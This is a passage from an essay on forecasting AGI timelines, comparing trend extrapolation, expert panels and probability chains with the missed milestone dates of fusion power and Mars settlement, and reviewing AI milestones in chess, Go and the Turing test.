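But agreement with current opinion is a weak test, because current opinion may be wrong. The measurements since 2020 show how fast effective compute has grown, but not how much of it AGI needs. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* calls this the hard part of the problem and says Cotra got it seriously wrong. Rose Hadshar, who compared Cotra's forecasts with those of professional forecasters, describes the model's output as the chance that the necessary computation will be attainable by a given year. Turning this into a forecast of AI requires assuming that researchers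 with enough computation will soon work out what to do with it, so that the remaining work is what Armstrong and Sotala call grind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the approach when it came out, partly because he expected a new way of building AI to make the old requirements irrelevant. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that he was attacking assumptions about the development of transformative AI that the model doesn't make. Alexander points out that no such shift had happened by 2026, although Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did. The forecast will probably be too late if an entirely new method does arrive, and it will be too early if existing methods lack something that more computation can't supply.

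### How errors grow with the forecast horizon

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied how far ahead people can trust this kind of projection in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). They collected historical costs for 53 technologies and modelled each cost as falling at a steady percentage rate, with random disturbances. They then made forecasts from earlier dates, using only the data available at the time, and compared them with what happened.

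In the simplest version of their model, the typical error in a forecast τ years ahead is:

K × √(τ + τ² / m)

K is the typical size of a yearly disturbance, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term under the root comes from future disturbances, some of which cancel out. The τ² / m term comes from misjudging the trend. That mistake repeats in the same direction every year, so it accounts for most of the error in long-range forecasts.

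A forecast based on five past changes has a typical error of about 1.1 K after one year, 3.2 K after five years and 10 K after twenty. With twenty past changes, the twenty-year error drops to 6.3 K. Suppose K is 15% and the cost falls by about 10% a year. An error of 10 K is then 1.5 in the natural logarithm of the cost, so the predicted cost is about 4.5 times too high or too low, and the technology could reach a target price some 15 years earlier or later than predicted.

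Farmer and Lafond found that very different technologies had similar forecast errors after adjusting for how much each technology's rate of progress varied from year to year and how much one year's disturbance carried over into the next. A forecaster can therefore estimate how wrong a projection is likely to be, even for a technology that nobody has forecast before. The method assumes that the past trend will continue.

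Extrapolating a trend also requires a target measured on the same scale. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. They knew Kasparov's rating, so they could extend the trend to that level. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues suggest that most other AI forecasts did worse because their targets were much less specific. These researchers knew of no metric for progress towards human-level AI. Some forecasters now extrapolate the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, but they still have to decide what length would amount to AGI.

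### Asking experts

Where there is no suitable curve, forecasters often rely on judgement. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the *Delphi method* for forecasting. It combines experts' opinions without a meeting where the most senior or talkative person dominates. Organizers question the experts separately, then send them all an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons so that they can reconsider. They may repeat this several times.

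Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a version of the method to decide which questions about AI forecasting deserved research. They invited 32 experts, and 15 answered open questions in the first round. The organizers merged similar answers and asked for comments, and then 12 of the 15 rated the resulting questions and methods for importance and feasibility. The group thought statistical methods were more promising overall, but that judgement could usefully supplement them.

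The dates given by a Delphi panel usually move closer together between rounds. This is an improvement if the experts have learned from each other's reasons, but they may just be moving towards the majority. The method works best when experts make different mistakes. If 15 experts' errors are independent, the error in their average is typically about a quarter of one expert's error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because everyone has read the same papers, the error in the average is 73% of one expert's error, and adding a thousand more experts barely reduces it.

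Starting in about 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers with around twenty years' experience how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in that time. They typically answered 5% to 10%, and hardly any had noticed progress speeding up. At a constant speed, the remaining distance would take another 180 to 380 years.

Hanson's question has the advantage of covering past work that the researchers know well. It doesn't need a list of steps, but it assumes that researchers can judge how much progress is needed in total from the progress made so far. Davidson designed his model partly to avoid questions about "what percentage of the way" the field has come.

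The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption of constant speed. If the speed of progress had been doubling every ten years and kept doubling, a subfield that had covered 5% of the distance in twenty years would finish in about 39 more years instead of 380. One that had covered 10% would need about 30 instead of 180. Researchers may find it hard to notice such an acceleration while total progress is still small.

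*Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a US National Research Council report for the defence department, put reducing the risk of surprise ahead of predicting exact dates. It recommended a permanent forecasting system that would gather information from many kinds of people and watch for *signposts*, events that would indicate that a disruptive technology was coming. Forecasters can find signposts by imagining a future in which the technology exists and working backwards.

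A signpost is useful for forecasting if it is more likely to appear when the technology is close than when it isn't. It doesn't have to be a required step, and the list of signposts doesn't have to be complete. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. A particular signpost has a 60% chance of appearing soon if the technology will arrive in that time and a 20% chance if it won't. Seeing the signpost should raise the forecast to 25%, and not seeing it should lower it to about 5%. For AGI, the 60% and the 20% are hard to estimate because no AGI has arrived before.

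### Multiplying the odds

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders do use a list of requirements, but a very general one that doesn't describe how AGI would work. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they estimate the chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and on a large scale. Sanders worked at OpenAI at the time. They give each requirement a probability on the assumption that the world has met the previous ones:

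| Requirement by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running a system costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
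| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The 16% for cost comes from comparing computers with brains. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and they expect it to improve no more than about 100-fold within 15 years. AGI might need much less computation than a brain, but they doubt that it will need little enough to close the remaining gap.

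Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result, and they discuss two ways such a calculation can go wrong.

A forecast that multiplies the probabilities of a chain of requirements can come out too low if it leaves out alternative routes. If a goal can be reached in two independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the total is 19%, but a chain that describes only one of them gives 10%. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" replies that its requirements are too general to commit it to particular algorithms. Its only firm technical assumption is that AGI will run on semiconductor chips from expensive factories, which is hard to dispute for 2043. The requirement that AGI learn faster than humans is more doubtful. An AI system that took several years to learn a job could then be copied many times, so it might replace workers without learning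 faster than they do.

The other mistake is to treat linked events as independent. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance at each, his overall chance was about 2%, but he won. A candidate who has survived five stages is evidently stronger than people thought, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. One surprising result doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the example shows how easily people forget to update the later probabilities.

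Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they did update theirs. For example, they assume that a world on the way to AGI will build chip factories and power stations much faster than today. They also think that success makes some obstacles worse, since governments would have stronger reasons to regulate AI, and countries falling behind would have stronger reasons to go to war. The five risks of derailment together reduce the total by more than half.

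This is a reasonable answer in principle, but readers can't check whether the adjustments are large enough. The definition also accounts for much of the result. Without the requirements for robots, low cost and mass production, the remaining probabilities multiply to about 9%. That figure is rough because the later probabilities are conditional on the earlier requirements being met, but it suggests that someone forecasting only AI that can match people at cognitive work, at any price, could accept most of the paper's reasoning and still give a probability about twenty times as high.

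### How technology forecasts have turned out

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) also checked old technology forecasts to find out which methods work. Of the nine features it examined, only the forecast's method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones.

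Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, since more of the events they predicted eventually did, and that quantitative methods are best at predicting when. They also found that events were as likely to come earlier than predicted as later, so there is no general reason to add years to every technology forecast.

For AGI, this favours measured trends over experts' feelings about dates, if someone can find a trend that leads to AGI. The study's quantitative forecasts were based on something measurable. Putting a guess about AGI into a formula, as Davidson and Cotra both had to do with some of their numbers, makes it look quantitative but not more accurate.

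Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) assessed longer-range forecasts, made in the 1990s, of the military technology that would exist by 2020. About two years before that date, they asked experts to compare the forecasts with existing technology, and found them quite accurate overall. This suggests that forecasts 20 or 30 years ahead can be accurate. However, these predictions may have been easy, and armed forces can help make a prediction come true by paying for the technology.

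The forecasts were significantly more accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those that act physically on the world. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, though they couldn't explain why. AGI is an information technology on most definitions, but the predictions scored in these studies were mostly about particular devices and capabilities. Assessors could judge whether a predicted sensor or vehicle existed by the time of the study, which is much harder for a general ability that people define in several ways.

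## Do milestones make fusion power and space settlement predictable?

Assessors would recognize a fusion power plant or a town on Mars as easily as a new sensor, and engineers can list much of what each would need. Yet most of the forecast dates that have passed in these two fields were wrong, often by decades. This suggests that identifiable milestones don't make dates reliable, although they have been useful in other ways.

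### The number fusion has to reach

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so they fuse in useful numbers only when the fuel is hot enough to become a *plasma*, a gas of charged particles. The reactions have to replace heat as fast as the plasma loses it.

The British engineer John Lawson worked out in 1955 what this requires. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, go through his calculation and extend it to modern machines. Each reaction produces a neutron, which escapes with about 80% of the energy, and a helium nucleus, which can heat the plasma with the other 20%. For each cubic metre of plasma, the heating and the loss by conduction are:

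heating = n² × R × ε / 4

loss = 3 × n × T / τ

Here n is the density of nuclei, T is the temperature, R measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, and ε is the energy of one helium nucleus. The *energy confinement time*, τ, is roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if nothing replaced it. If we set the heating equal to the loss and rearrange, we get:

n × T × τ = 12 × T² / (R × ε)

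The left side is the *triple product* of density, temperature and confinement time. The right side depends only on temperature and is lowest at about 14 kiloelectronvolts (keV), or roughly 160 million degrees Celsius. After allowing for the energy that the plasma radiates away, the triple product has to reach about 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³ for the plasma to keep itself hot without outside help, which physicists call *ignition*. This requirement is the Lawson criterion.

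Engineers can trade the plasma's density against how long it is confined. A tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine with strong magnets, holds a very thin plasma for about a second. A laser can crush a pellet of fuel to an enormous density for about a tenth of a billionth of a second. Both approaches need high temperatures, because below 4.3 keV the plasma radiates more energy than the helium nuclei produced by fusion supply, however well it is confined.

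### Seventy years of measurements

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists published results going back to 1957. The table shows some of the best results from machines that confine plasma with magnetic fields, and how far each fell short of 2.9 × 10²¹.

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA (UK) | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3,200,000-fold |
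| 1969 | T-3 (USSR) | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 145,000-fold |
| 1976 | PLT (US) | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 900-fold |
| 1984 | Alcator C (US) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 24-fold |
| 1991 | JET (UK) | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 5-fold |
| 1995 | TFTR (US) | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 4-fold |

AGI has no comparable measure, so nobody can say that the AI systems of 1969 fell short of AGI by a factor of 145,000, or that a system that scores 57% is within a factor of two of the goal.

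Measurements can also expose a mistake quickly. In January 1958, scientists working on ZETA announced that they had detected neutrons, and John Cockcroft, the laboratory's director, said he was 90% certain that they came from fusion in a hot plasma. Within months, measurements of the neutrons' energies showed that they came instead from a small number of nuclei that instabilities had accelerated, and the laboratory withdrew the claim.

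But a forecast based on the same measurements would have got the date badly wrong. The record doubled about every 1.7 years between 1969 and 1995, so a forecaster who extended that trend in 1995 would have expected a tokamak to reach 2.9 × 10²¹ in about 1998. According to Wurzel and Hsu's figures, no tokamak had even beaten TFTR's record by 2025. The trend came from a succession of larger and better machines, and it stopped when governments took decades to build the next one.

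The triple product isn't a perfect measure of distance from ignition either. TFTR's record plasma was at 43 keV, far above the ideal temperature, so it was further from ignition than the table suggests. Its fusion power was only 16% of the power used to heat it. JET reached 63% in 1997 with a lower triple product.

### From a hot plasma to a power station

The ratio of fusion energy to the energy delivered to the plasma or fuel target is the *scientific gain*. A gain of 1 is scientific breakeven, but a power station also loses energy when it turns electricity into heating and when it turns heat back into electricity. *Engineering gain* is the electricity left over to sell, divided by the electricity the plant uses to run itself:

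engineering gain = a × b × (scientific gain + 1) − 1

In this formula, a is the efficiency of turning heat into electricity, about 40% in an ordinary steam plant, and b is the efficiency of turning electricity into heating energy. Wurzel and Hsu give typical values of b for different designs, from which we can work out the scientific gain at which a plant would just power itself:

| | Magnetic machine | Laser plant |
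|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of heating (b) | 70% | 10% |
| Scientific gain at which the plant powers itself | 2.6 | 24 |
| Scientific gain for practical power | about 20 | about 100 |
| Best scientific gain so far | 0.63 | 4.13 |

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser in California, was the first machine to pass scientific breakeven. On 5 December 2022 it delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) to a fuel capsule and got 3.15 MJ out, according to Laser Focus World's *National Ignition Facility achieves fusion ignition* (2022). The lasers drew more than 300 to 400 MJ from the grid (Kritcher, 2023, *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*), so the fusion energy was about 1% of the electricity used.

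NIF's best result is 8.6 MJ of fusion energy from 2.08 MJ of laser energy, a scientific gain of about 4, in April 2025. That was still the record in November 2026, according to *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. It describes how researchers more than doubled the output of comparable shots, without using more laser energy, by changing how tungsten is distributed in the capsule's shell. NIF would still need a gain of about 365 to power itself if it drew 300 MJ per shot and converted heat to electricity at 40% efficiency. Much of that gap is due to NIF's old and inefficient lasers, which its designers built for weapons research.

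A laser power station would also have to fire about 5 to 20 times a second, as OKDIARIO's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target* notes. NIF had achieved ignition ten times by October 2025. Any deuterium-tritium plant also needs materials that can survive years of neutron bombardment and a way to make its own tritium, which is scarce in nature.

Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain as one of three equally important requirements for commercial fusion, along with economics and social acceptance. They point out that most private companies have chosen designs with lower triple products than tokamaks or lasers have reached, because those designs might lead to cheaper power stations. The machine closest to ignition may not be the closest to commercial use, so even in fusion, the triple product doesn't show how far away a commercial plant is.

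### A funded project that missed its date

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a good test of whether milestones produce reliable dates, because it had a precise goal, a detailed plan and the money to carry it out. It opened in 2009, and its managers aimed to achieve ignition by the end of September 2012 but missed that deadline by ten years. In late 2013, NIF's best shots produced fusion energy equal to only about 1% of the laser energy. Computer models had predicted better implosions than the experiments produced.

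In October 2019, extrapolating the measurements would have given a date that was much too late. The gain had risen to about 0.03, and at the same percentage growth rate it would have passed 1 in the late 2030s. Instead it reached 0.69 in August 2021 and 1.5 the following year.

The jump happened because, at ignition, fusion heats the fuel faster than the heat escapes, and the extra heat causes more fusion. NIF's triple product was 1.6 × 10²² in both a 2017 shot and the August 2021 shot, but the gain in 2021 was more than twenty times as high. (The triple product needed for ignition is different for a laser target than for a tokamak.) A physicist could have known in 2019 that a jump was possible, but not when somebody would find the changes to the laser and capsule that caused it.

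### ITER and the private companies

ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, is supposed to produce ten times as much fusion power as the plasma absorbs, but it will not generate electricity. When the partners signed the agreement in 2006, they expected it to start operating in 2016. The date later moved to 2025 and then, in 2024, to 2034. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* puts the total delay at about 18 years and the extra cost of the latest delay at about €5 billion.

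The latest delay was partly due to cracks in the cooling pipes of ITER's thermal shield. Chlorine left over from silver plating, combined with mechanical stress, had corroded the pipes, and engineers decided to replace about 23 kilometres of them. Solving this required no new ideas in physics. Even the work that Armstrong and Sotala call grind can delay a project for years when no one has built such a machine before.

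Progress has recently sped up. 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* reports that workers lowered the sixth of nine sections of ITER's vacuum chamber into place in July 2026, nearly six months ahead of schedule. They expect to install the last one in mid-2027. The schedule still puts full magnetic power in 2036 and the first deuterium-tritium experiments in 2039, four years later than in the 2016 plan.

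Some private companies expect to be much quicker. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building SPARC, a smaller tokamak with stronger magnets. In 2021 it planned to have SPARC running in 2025. In January 2026 its marketing chief said that SPARC was about 70% complete and would switch on in 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The ‘Power Move’* (2026). By the end of July SPARC was about 80% complete, but the chief executive had no update on the completion date, as POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* reports.

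SPARC advanced ten percentage points towards completion in roughly seven months. At that rate, the remaining 20% would be finished in the autumn of 2027. The last stage often takes longer, because testing a complex machine reveals faults that nobody could find in the separate parts. In August 2026 the company was still saying that SPARC would demonstrate a scientific gain above 1, and *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) gives its reasons.

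CFS plans to follow SPARC with a power station, ARC, in the early 2030s. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) says ARC will turn about 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power into 400 megawatts of net electricity. When MIT and the company announced the project in 2018, they were aiming for a working plant within 15 years, so the power station's date has hardly moved, while SPARC's has slipped by two years. Either the schedule had slack, or CFS now expects to do the remaining work faster than it originally thought possible.

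Other companies have passed smaller milestones. General Fusion, a Canadian company that squeezes plasma mechanically, had reached 0.72 keV by July 2026, and its next targets were 1 keV and 10 keV, according to OKDIARIO's *A Canadian fusion machine just tripled its plasma temperature to 8.4 million°C*. MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) reports that the company announced on 8 October that it had passed 1 keV. The company had named that target in advance, but 1 keV is well below the 4.3 keV that even a perfectly confined plasma needs for ignition.

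### Always thirty years away

In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Since then, forecasters have often said that fusion power is a few decades away.

The joke describes a particular rate of delay. Suppose the expected date of a project slips by s years for every year that passes. If that continues, the real wait will be:

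announced wait / (1 − s)

If the slippage rate s is 0, the project finishes on time. If s is 0.5, it takes twice as long as announced. If s is 1, it never finishes, because the completion date moves back a year for every year that passes.

ITER's start date did this between 2006 and 2024, and was ten years away in both years. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 2034 start involves a more complete machine than the brief first test in the old plan. The date for deuterium-tritium experiments slipped by four years in the eight years between the 2016 and 2024 plans, a rate of half a year per year. At that rate, the announced wait of 15 years from 2024 would become 30, and the experiments would begin in 2054. A rate based on a single revision isn't very reliable, especially now that assembly is ahead of schedule.

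### The dates in the 1976 plan

People who defend fusion's record often point out that earlier forecasts came with a condition. In 1976, the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan called *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*. It set out the machines that researchers would need to build on the way to a demonstration power plant and gave different dates for different levels of funding:

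| Funding | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|
| Continued at a low level | Possibly never |
| Moderate | 2005 |
| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Accelerated | 1993 |
| Maximum useful effort | 1990 |

The US government raised spending on fusion during the energy crisis of the 1970s, and in 1980 Congress passed a law calling for a demonstration plant around the turn of the century. But Congress didn't provide the money for it, and the government cut fusion spending in the 1980s, when oil became cheap again. By the late 1980s, the budget was below even the lowest level in the plan.

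The fusion planners forecast what would happen at each level of funding, so the lack of a power plant in 2005 doesn't refute their plan. Anyone who wanted a single date also had to forecast the budget. Suppose someone in 1976 was 80% sure the engineers would finish by 2005 if they got at least moderate funding, but saw only a 25% chance that the government would provide it. They should then have put the chance of a plant by 2005 at about 20%, ignoring the small chance of success on a lower budget. Being certain that the engineers would finish with that funding would have raised that estimate only to 25%.

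More money might still not have produced a plant on time. The planners' technical dates never had a fair test, and the closest evidence is the record of projects that were funded. NIF missed its date by a decade, and ITER is late despite receiving many billions of euros. On this evidence, a forecaster should expect a well-funded fusion project to be late too, though probably less late than an unfunded one.

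In 2026, by contrast, fusion has many sources of money. *Fusion nucléaire*, from the French engineering publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, reports 66 private fusion projects, based on figures from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Commonwealth Fusion Systems alone has raised $4 billion. If the funding continues, forecasters will soon have a much better idea of whether fusion missed its dates mainly for lack of money.

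### The stages of a settlement on Mars

A self-sustaining settlement on Mars has no single number like the triple product, but engineers broadly agree on what it would require.

Settlers first need cheap transport, the stage with the most obvious progress. NASA engineer Harry Jones calculated in 2018 that carrying a kilogram to low Earth orbit cost about $54,500 on the Space Shuttle and about $2,700 on SpaceX's Falcon 9.

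Their ships then have to land on Mars, where the air is thick enough to heat a spacecraft dangerously but too thin for parachutes alone to slow a heavy one. The heaviest vehicle anyone has landed there, NASA's Perseverance rover, weighs about one tonne. A lander for people would probably weigh at least twenty times as much.

The crew would have to stay healthy on a round trip of two to three years. The longest single stay in space so far is about 14 months, in Earth orbit, where the planet's magnetic field blocks much of the radiation.

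Life support has to recycle nearly everything. The International Space Station recovers about 98% of its water, but its food comes from Earth. In the Biosphere 2 experiment in Arizona, eight people tried to live in a sealed building for two years, starting in 1991. Microbes in the soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and after 16 months the organizers had to pump more in. As with ZETA, a measurement clearly showed the failure.

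Finally, the settlement has to make all its own essentials, including spare parts, medicines and computer chips. Nobody has a good estimate of how many people this would take. The engineer Jean-Marc Salotti calculated in 2020 that 110 could be enough for survival, while Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, usually says about a million. Even with an agreed list of stages, these estimates of the size of the last one differ by a factor of about nine thousand.

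### Dates for Mars

In August 1969, two weeks after the first moonwalkers returned to Earth, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun presented a plan for sending people to Mars. Twelve astronauts would leave Earth in November 1981 in two ships with nuclear engines and reach Mars the following August. A government task group then offered President Nixon several programmes. The fastest ones would launch a Mars expedition in the early 1980s, a slower one would launch it in 1986, and another left the date open. Nixon approved only the Space Shuttle, and nobody has yet travelled to Mars.

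NASA had just met President Kennedy's 1961 deadline to land a man on the moon by the end of the decade. When he set it, only one American had been to space, for 15 minutes. The engineers still had to develop the rocket, the lander and the technique for joining spacecraft in orbit, and they finished with five months to spare. NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at more than 4%. Many of the same people worked on both programmes, so the difference in outcome had more to do with money and political support than with how clearly they could list the steps.

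Musk's forecasts are a more recent test. SpaceX depends less on a president's approval because its money comes largely from its own business and investors.

| Year | Musk's forecast |
|---|---|
| 2011 | A person on Mars in 10 years at best, 15 to 20 at worst |
| 2016 | First crew leaves in 2024 |
| 2017 | Cargo ships land in 2022 and a crew leaves in 2024 |
| 2020 | Crew in 2026, or possibly 2024 |
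| 2024 | Ships without crew in 2026, and a crew in 2028 |
| 2025 | A 50% chance of a flight without crew in late 2026 |
| 2026 | A city on the moon first, and work on a Mars city in five to seven years |

Musk called some of these dates aspirational, and the upper end of his 2011 range hasn't passed yet. But SpaceX landed nothing on Mars in 2022 and sent nobody in 2024. In February 2026 he announced that the company had shifted its focus to the moon. He thought a self-growing city might take less than ten years there and more than twenty on Mars. The moon was still the company's priority going into late 2026, when the next chance to fly to Mars arrives.

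Missing a launch period by a few weeks delays a flight to Mars by more than two years, because Earth and Mars are in a good position for one only about every 26 months. Forecasters can calculate these periods decades in advance, but they don't know whether a ship will be ready or whether its owner will still want to go.

Between 2016 and 2024, Musk's date for the first crew to Mars slipped from 2024 to 2028, or half a year per year, the same rate as ITER's deuterium-tritium experiments. Someone in 2024 could have assumed that rate would continue and predicted 2032 instead. The shift to the moon now makes even 2032 look early, because a correction based on past delays can account for habitual optimism but not for a change of plan.

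### Does "self-sustaining" mean more than "AGI"?

Musk has suggested judging a city on Mars by whether it would die out if ships from Earth stopped coming for any reason. This test gives a more definite endpoint than most definitions of AGI. People may disagree about which cognitive tasks matter, but a settlement that runs out of insulin has clearly failed. Observers could also measure the city's progress by listing its imports and checking which ones it could replace.

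The test still needs a minimum duration, because a settlement with large stores of medicine and spare parts could last for years without being able to make any. It also needs a rule on whether the settlement may become poorer or lose people. A reasonable operational definition might be that the settlement receives no cargo for ten years and ends the period with at least as many people and working machines as it had at the start.

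Nobody would willingly run this experiment on settlers, so observers would have to judge from production records whether the settlement could survive, and they might disagree about rare but essential items. Planned Obsolescence's "completely self-sufficient AI population" has the same problem. It is almost identical to Musk's criterion, with AI systems in place of the settlers and humanity in place of the supply ships.

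The criterion for a settlement is therefore clearer than the usual criteria for AGI, but that is because of the goal chosen, and forecasters can choose an equally clear goal for AI. The clearer goal also hasn't made it easier to predict when people will settle Mars, because most of the uncertainty is about landing, life support, manufacturing and who will pay.

### What milestones are good for

Fusion physicists know more about their goal than AGI researchers know about theirs. They can calculate the conditions a plasma must reach, measure how close a machine has come and recognize when a claim is false. AGI researchers can recognize false claims about particular tests, but they have no accepted way to calculate what AGI requires or measure how close a system has come to it.

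Fusion is better understood than AGI, and settling Mars has a list of stages, but neither has a record of reliable dates. Someone who distrusts a forecast of AGI by 2035 only because AGI lacks milestones therefore needs another reason to trust a forecast of fusion by 2035. There may still be good reasons to trust the AGI forecast less. When a fusion date is missed, engineers can usually find out which part is late and by how much, and use this to improve the next forecast. If AGI doesn't arrive by the forecast date, its forecasters may not even agree on what was missing.

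A set of forecasts that nobody had selected for their results would be stronger evidence for dates based on milestones. Researchers could record the dates that fusion and space companies give for named achievements, along with how much money each project has secured, and later compare those dates with what happened. If the well-funded projects usually finished within a year or two of their dates, even for goals ten years ahead, researchers could fairly conclude that milestones make a field predictable once it is funded. A comparison with equally well-funded projects whose steps nobody could list would also help, since money or good management might explain the success.

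The next few years should provide some of this evidence. CFS expects to switch on SPARC in 2027, ITER plans to install its last chamber section the same year, and the fusion company Helion has agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028. One project finishing on time wouldn't prove much, because at least one of the 66 private projects is likely to do so by luck.

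## Do the AI milestones already passed show how much is left?

AI has passed many milestones, including beating the best human players at chess and Go, passing a version of the Turing test, and scoring almost perfectly on puzzles that earlier systems could barely begin to solve. People once took several of these achievements as signs that general intelligence was near. The older ones turned out to mean much less than people had expected, but the recent ones are harder to dismiss.

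### Chess

The mathematician Claude Shannon thought chess was an ideal problem for computers, partly because people believed that playing it well required thinking. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he wrote that a solution would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon went further in 1958, writing that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

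Simon and Newell also predicted that year that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but the best programs of 1968 were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*. *ComputerChess History*, written before any computer had beaten Garry Kasparov in a match, says the prediction failed because researchers badly underestimated how complex human thought is and how hard it would be to model. But IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that eventually beat Kasparov, didn't model human thought.

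Deep Blue relied mainly on search. For each legal move, it worked through the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those and so on. It scored the resulting positions and picked the move that left it best off if the opponent also played well. Its special chess chips let it examine about 200 million positions a second. *In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest* (2017), a hostile essay about thinking machines, points out that apart from this scoring, Deep Blue had nothing resembling a sense of what it means to succeed.

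The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied to such critics in 1997 that an aeroplane really flies even though it doesn't flap its wings. This is a fair defence of Deep Blue as a chess player. But Newell, Shaw and Simon had expected a chess machine to reveal something about thinking in general, and Deep Blue couldn't even play draughts. Its success showed that chess takes less general intelligence than they had assumed.

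### Go

After Deep Blue's victory, Go looked like a better test. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and it is hard to write a formula that scores a position. In July 1997, the New York Times quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who thought it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. The article suggested that beating a human champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as real intelligence.

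In March 2016, 19 years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Like Deep Blue, AlphaGo searched through possible moves, but it used neural networks to suggest which moves to consider and to estimate who was winning. The networks had learned this from human games and from playing against themselves. In 2017 AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules.

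Go therefore led to a more general method than chess did. AI companies now use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind AlphaZero, to teach language models to reason. But AlphaZero itself could only play board games. Today's models get their broad abilities largely from training on huge amounts of text. The Go programs didn't use that training, so someone who followed only Go in 2016 would have missed much of what came next.

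Even the mastery of Go was less complete than it seemed. A few years later, researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. It found a way to slowly encircle KataGo's stones that KataGo failed to counter. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the technique and, without a computer's help during play, won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

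### The Turing test

When Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950, he predicted that in about fifty years, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a person after five minutes of conversation by text. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had participants chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then decide which was the person. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like a particular kind of young internet user, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time, so they were right 27% of the time, far below Turing's 70%.

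Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human only 36% of the time when it lacked that persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time. Much of GPT-4.5's success depended on a page of acting instructions, which suggests that the test measures both intelligence and skill at imitating casual conversation.

Many people had expected a machine that passed the Turing test to be able to do almost anything a person could do at a keyboard. GPT-4.5 passed but couldn't, and OpenAI withdrew it from its service for software developers a few months later. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had rejected the expectation in 2013. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) quotes him as saying that Turing never intended the test as the way to decide whether a machine was really intelligent.

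### Benchmarks since 2025

Deep Blue and AlphaGo each played one game, while a single general-purpose model now gets high scores on many tests that have little in common. Those scores are therefore better evidence of progress towards AGI than the victories at chess and Go.

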